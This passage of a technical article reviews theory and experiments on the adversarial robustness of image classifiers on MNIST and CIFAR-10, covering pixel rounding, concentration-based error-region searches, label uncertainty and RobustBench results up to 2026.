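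For trained networks, Daniely cites results by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, both about ℓ2 attacks on two-layer networks. Another result, by Shamir and colleagues, concerns attacks that can change only a few coordinates, but by any amount.

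## What do image datasets show about ℓ∞ robustness?

The exact results for the cube describe classes spread evenly over large regions. Real images fill the cube far less evenly, so ℓ∞ attacks on them may be much weaker or stronger than those results suggest. MNIST's handwritten digits are an extreme case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white.

### Rounding every pixel

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* pointed out that MNIST has a trivial defence against ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 1/2, and then labels the black-and-white image. The reviewer therefore expected no meaningful limits on ℓ∞ robustness for this dataset.

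If every pixel of a digit is exactly 0 or 1, rounding each pixel to the nearer of those values undoes any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1/2. For example, an attack of size 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding returns them to 0 and 1. Any classifier applied after rounding therefore receives the original image and loses no accuracy to the attack.

Such a digit is a corner of the cube. Any two corners are 1 apart in ℓ∞, even if they differ in only one pixel. Rounding divides the cube into smaller cubes with sides of 1/2, one for each corner, and an attack smaller than 1/2 can't move a digit out of its smaller cube. The corners have no volume, so the density factor is infinite and the cube theorem guarantees nothing.

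Rounding helps much less under ℓ2. An attacker can flip a pixel with a change of slightly more than 1/2, which adds slightly more than 1/4 to the squared distance. An ℓ2 attack of size 1.5 can therefore flip eight pixels.

The defence also weakens when pixels are grey, because an attack of size ε can flip any pixel within ε of 1/2. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attack of 8/255 could flip about 193 of the 3,072 values. Rounding would also remove most of the photograph's detail.

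Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed how much the corners help even without a rounding step in the classifier. They rounded the MNIST images and trained a network on them with a method that also proves an upper limit on its error under attack. The network mislabelled 2.35% of the rounded test digits, and the proof showed that no allowed attack could raise that error above 3.00%. On the original digits, which look almost the same to a person, the same method could only prove a limit of 37.70%.

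### The same pictures with different distances

Ding and colleagues explain this difference by observing that a reversible change to all images can't affect the lowest ordinary error a classifier can reach, because the classifier could undo the change first. But it can affect the lowest error under attack, because it can change the distances between images while the attacker's budget stays the same.

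They tested this on CIFAR-10 by pushing each colour value x away from the middle of its range:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2.

At p = 2 the formula leaves pixel values unchanged, and as p grows it comes closer to rounding each value to 0 or 1. At p = 4, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.28. The difference between them more than doubles, so an attack of 8/255 covers a smaller fraction of it. Two values near 0, or two near 1, move closer together instead. For MNIST, the researchers did the reverse and smoothed the digits to make their edges greyer.

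For each version of the data, Ding and colleagues trained some networks normally and others with adversarial training, which attacks the images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. The normally trained networks had about the same ordinary accuracy across versions, but the adversarially trained ones differed significantly in robust accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly under attack. Even gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the mid-tones of a photograph, changed robust accuracy. The researchers examined the distances between classes and the volume that an attacker can reach without leaving the cube, but found no definitive explanation.

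They also suggested that CIFAR-10 might be harder to defend than MNIST because its images are distributed more like points in a unit ball than like points in a cube. They based this on two ℓ2 guarantees for ten equally common classes and a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 97% of points in the ball can be attacked at ε = 0.09, and at least 94% of points in the cube can be attacked at ε = 0.5.

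This comparison has the same problem with units as the one between the sphere and the cube. Two random points are about 1.4 apart in the ball and 22.6 apart in the cube. The attack on the ball is therefore 6.4% of the typical distance and the attack on the cube only 2.2%, so the cube isn't safer relative to these distances.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues used the enlarged digits described earlier, which they called "big MNIST", to test whether adding dimensions makes a dataset harder to defend. Each pixel becomes a b × b block, so the 28×28 images grow to 56×56 for b = 2 and 112×112 for b = 4. The networks for the three sizes differed only in the fully connected layer, which had to fit the larger input.

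Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 5 compares the best possible classifiers for the different sizes. Suppose that every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance ε for at least a share p of a class. Then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and the converse also holds. Two ways of converting a classifier from one size to the other explain why:

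1. A classifier for large images can also label small ones if we enlarge them first. Enlarging an altered image turns a change of ℓ2 length ε into one of length bε. An attack of size ε on the small image therefore gives an attack of size bε on the large one.
2. A classifier for small images can also label large ones if we first average each block. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 length of any change by at least a factor of b. An attack of size bε on the large image therefore gives an attack of size at most ε on the small one.

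Normally trained networks didn't follow this rule, since they became easier to fool as the images grew. For adversarially trained networks, the curves of attack success against attack size matched the theorem's prediction for the best possible classifiers. The curve for 56×56 images was twice as wide as the 28×28 curve, and the 112×112 curve was twice as wide again. Success also rose sharply around a critical attack size, as the cube theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. But the curves would also double in width if all three networks fell short of the limit by the same factor.

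The researchers then compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and a similar number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this partly to CIFAR-10's lower density factor, because neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in digits, but they didn't measure it for either dataset. The size of the difference also depends on how much the researchers enlarged the digits. By Theorem 5, the 112×112 version can tolerate ℓ2 attacks twice as large as the 56×56 version, although the task is the same.

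All these experiments used ℓ2 attacks, so they don't test the weak ℓ∞ guarantee on the cube. Enlarging the digits doesn't affect the best possible robustness under ℓ∞, so the best possible curves for the three sizes would coincide instead of doubling in width.

### How slowly can an error region grow?

Researchers can also test the geometric explanation directly on data. The images that a classifier mislabels form its error region. If we expand this region by ε, it contains every image that an attacker can turn into an error. We measure a region's size by the share of the data it contains, not by its volume.

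If every region with 5% of the images grew to contain 90% of them, no classifier with a 5% error rate could be robust. A single region that grows slowly is enough to disprove that every region grows this much. Another NeurIPS reviewer explained that one can search for such a region in one part of the data and then measure its growth in the rest, without further theory.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* describes such a search for ℓ∞ attacks:

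1. Rank the images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense areas come first.
2. Group the densest images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the share of images used for the clusters until the error region has the required size.

The error region then avoids the dense areas, so a small expansion should reach few additional images. On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes and an attack of size 8/255, the error region contained 5.94% of the test images before expansion and 18.13% after. The expanded region contained only 13.69% of the training images, which shows that the boxes had partly adapted to the images used in the search.

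Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead, motivated by their extension of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Like a robust linear classifier, a slow-growing half-space needs weights w for which the weighted sums of the images vary a lot compared with ‖w‖₁. The researchers started from the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data, and raised the weights to different powers, which changes how strongly a few large weights dominate.

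The first test of the method used 30,000 random points from a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions. Among regions that contain half the distribution, the smallest possible expansion at ε = 1 covers 84.13% of it. The half-space search found a region whose expansion covered 84.18%, while every region the box search found expanded to cover all the points.

The table compares the two searches on images. The last column, calculated from Diskin and Samotij's inequality, gives a lower bound on the expansion of any region in a uniformly filled cube if the region starts with the same share as the half-space.

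| Data and attack size | Box search | Half-space search | Lower limit for uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% | 5.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 6.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% | 8.25% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% | 3.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 14.4% |

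MNIST and CIFAR-10 both contain error regions that grow more slowly than any region of the same size could in a uniformly filled cube. The difference is small for CIFAR-10 and very large for MNIST. Correlated pixels are a likely reason, because they let images vary widely in directions that combine many pixels.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the estimated maximum robust accuracy that concentration allows rose from about 82% with the box search to about 93.7% with the half-space search. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

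A search only finds examples of slow-growing regions, so it can't set an upper limit on robustness. The reviewer who suggested rounding misread the 28.83% in the table as proof that a classifier with 6% errors can't be more than 71% robust at 16/255. The half-space found later leaves 92.7% of the images out of reach at the same attack size.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* also compared its regions with trained networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, attacks succeeded on 10.70% of images against the network of Mądry and colleagues, while a region with a similar initial error grew to 8.28%. This suggested that the network was close to the limit, but the half-space grows only to 1.75%, which removes most of the support for that conclusion. For ℓ2 attacks of size 1.5 on MNIST, a similar search using balls instead of boxes found a region that grew from 1.08% to 2.12%, while attacks of that size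 fooled the best network of the time on 20% of the digits.

### Errors that a trained classifier would make

A slow-growing region shows that concentration doesn't rule out a robust classifier, but it doesn't provide one. To build one from a half-space, we would have to label every image outside it correctly and every image inside it incorrectly, which requires already knowing the correct labels. Prescott and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm may be unable to find such a classifier.

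These measurements also compare a classifier's label with the true class of the altered image, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The searches therefore test only whether a small number of ordinary errors must let an attacker turn many other images into errors.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, criticise the searches for ignoring the labels, so that randomly reassigning the classes would not change the result. Zhang and Evans illustrate the problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, and a true boundary halfway between them. Under ℓ2 attacks, the error region that grows least is the side of one cloud farthest from the other class. The points there are the easiest to label, whereas a trained classifier is more likely to make mistakes near the boundary.

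To find more realistic error regions, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

An image's uncertainty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone chooses the same other label. For example, an image officially labelled "cat" has an uncertainty of 0.5 if 70% of people label it "cat" and 20% label it "dog". More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks mislabelled had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

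Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% ordinary errors, this reduced the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%. The 82% isn't a proven limit either, since a better search might find a region that is just as ambiguous but grows more slowly.

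They also tested how much a classifier gains by declining to label ambiguous images. Excluding the 2% of test images whose uncertainty exceeded 0.7 raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. The most ambiguous images therefore account for very few of its failures under attack.

### Why concentrated data can be safe

The black-and-white digits meet Pal and colleagues' condition for robustness, which is that each class is concentrated in its own set and these sets are far enough apart. Each image is a corner of the cube, and any two different corners are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the ε-expansions of different classes can't overlap when ε is below 1/2. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is one way to build the robust classifier that the condition guarantees.

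Pal and colleagues argue that photographs are probably concentrated too. By their theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated. People recognise photographs robustly, and researchers have built classifiers with proven robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The inference is weaker if the classes have very different sizes. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is 95% accurate under any attack, even if the dog images fill a large part of the space.

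They recommend designing classifiers to use this structure, and tried doing so for data that lie near a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces. For each image, their method proves that the label stays the same throughout a polyhedron around it, which can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST, their method and randomized smoothing, a standard method for proving robustness, each covered some changes that the other did not.

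### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 was 73.71%. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of the test images correctly when there is no attack, so an attack can turn a correct label into a wrong one for about 20% of all test images.

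RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these fail. This happened with MeanSparse, a modification of the same network. Bunzel lists it as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. None of the 98 robust models that Bunzel counted in July 2026 was published after 2024.

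The next table compares these results with the limits from the searches.

| Error region or network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Error without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 93.7% (not ruled out) |
| Region with ambiguous labels found by Zhang and Evans | about 8% | about 82% (not ruled out) |
| Best network on RobustBench | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 44.0% |
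| Normally trained network | 5.2% | 0.0% |

The normally trained network and the half-space have the same ordinary error rate, but attacks succeed on every image against the network and fail on nearly 94% against the half-space. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how exposed the images are, which depends on where the errors lie. The errors of ordinary networks lie close to every test image.

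### Explanations for the remaining gap

Part of the gap comes from training, because robust accuracy rises with larger networks and more data. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained with 100 million synthetic images. Their robust accuracy is 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from the smallest network to the largest. An earlier method with the same architecture as the largest network reached 57.1% without extra training data and 65.9% with it.

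Small networks trained with fast methods are still far behind in late 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for the small network ResNet-18. The fast training method it builds on failed in half of its runs because of catastrophic overfitting, where a network suddenly loses its robustness to strong attacks during training. Adding a safeguard prevented this in all four runs, and the result beat the strongest published fast method by 0.46 percentage points.

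Robust training also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best normally trained model, and 7.6 points less accurate than normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The gap is larger for harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same attack size is 42.66%.

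A geometric explanation comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. They then measured the number of dimensions in which the samples vary with the participation ratio,

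(λ₁ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_n²),

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

Each class of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with only about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's classes and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every image, so an attacker needs only a small change to move an image into another class. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional classes had lower robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had far more dimensions per class than the photographs do.

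They support the argument with a simplified model in which each class is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its average squared ℓ2 distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 still corresponds to a change of about 33/255 in a typical colour value, four times the usual budget of 8/255. The model explains why other classes come closer as the dimension rises, but not why a change of 8/255 is enough to reach them.

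On some tasks, a classifier can be robust to ℓ∞ attacks even when its classes are high-dimensional. When two classes fill opposite halves of the cube, the one-pixel classifier keeps about 94% of each class safe at 8/255, although each of its regions has a participation ratio of about 3,071. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until their classes are as low-dimensional as those of people, but that doesn't hold for this task. The correlation across the 18 networks could still reflect something specific to photographs, or it could be a side effect of adversarial training, which changes both the dimension and the robustness.
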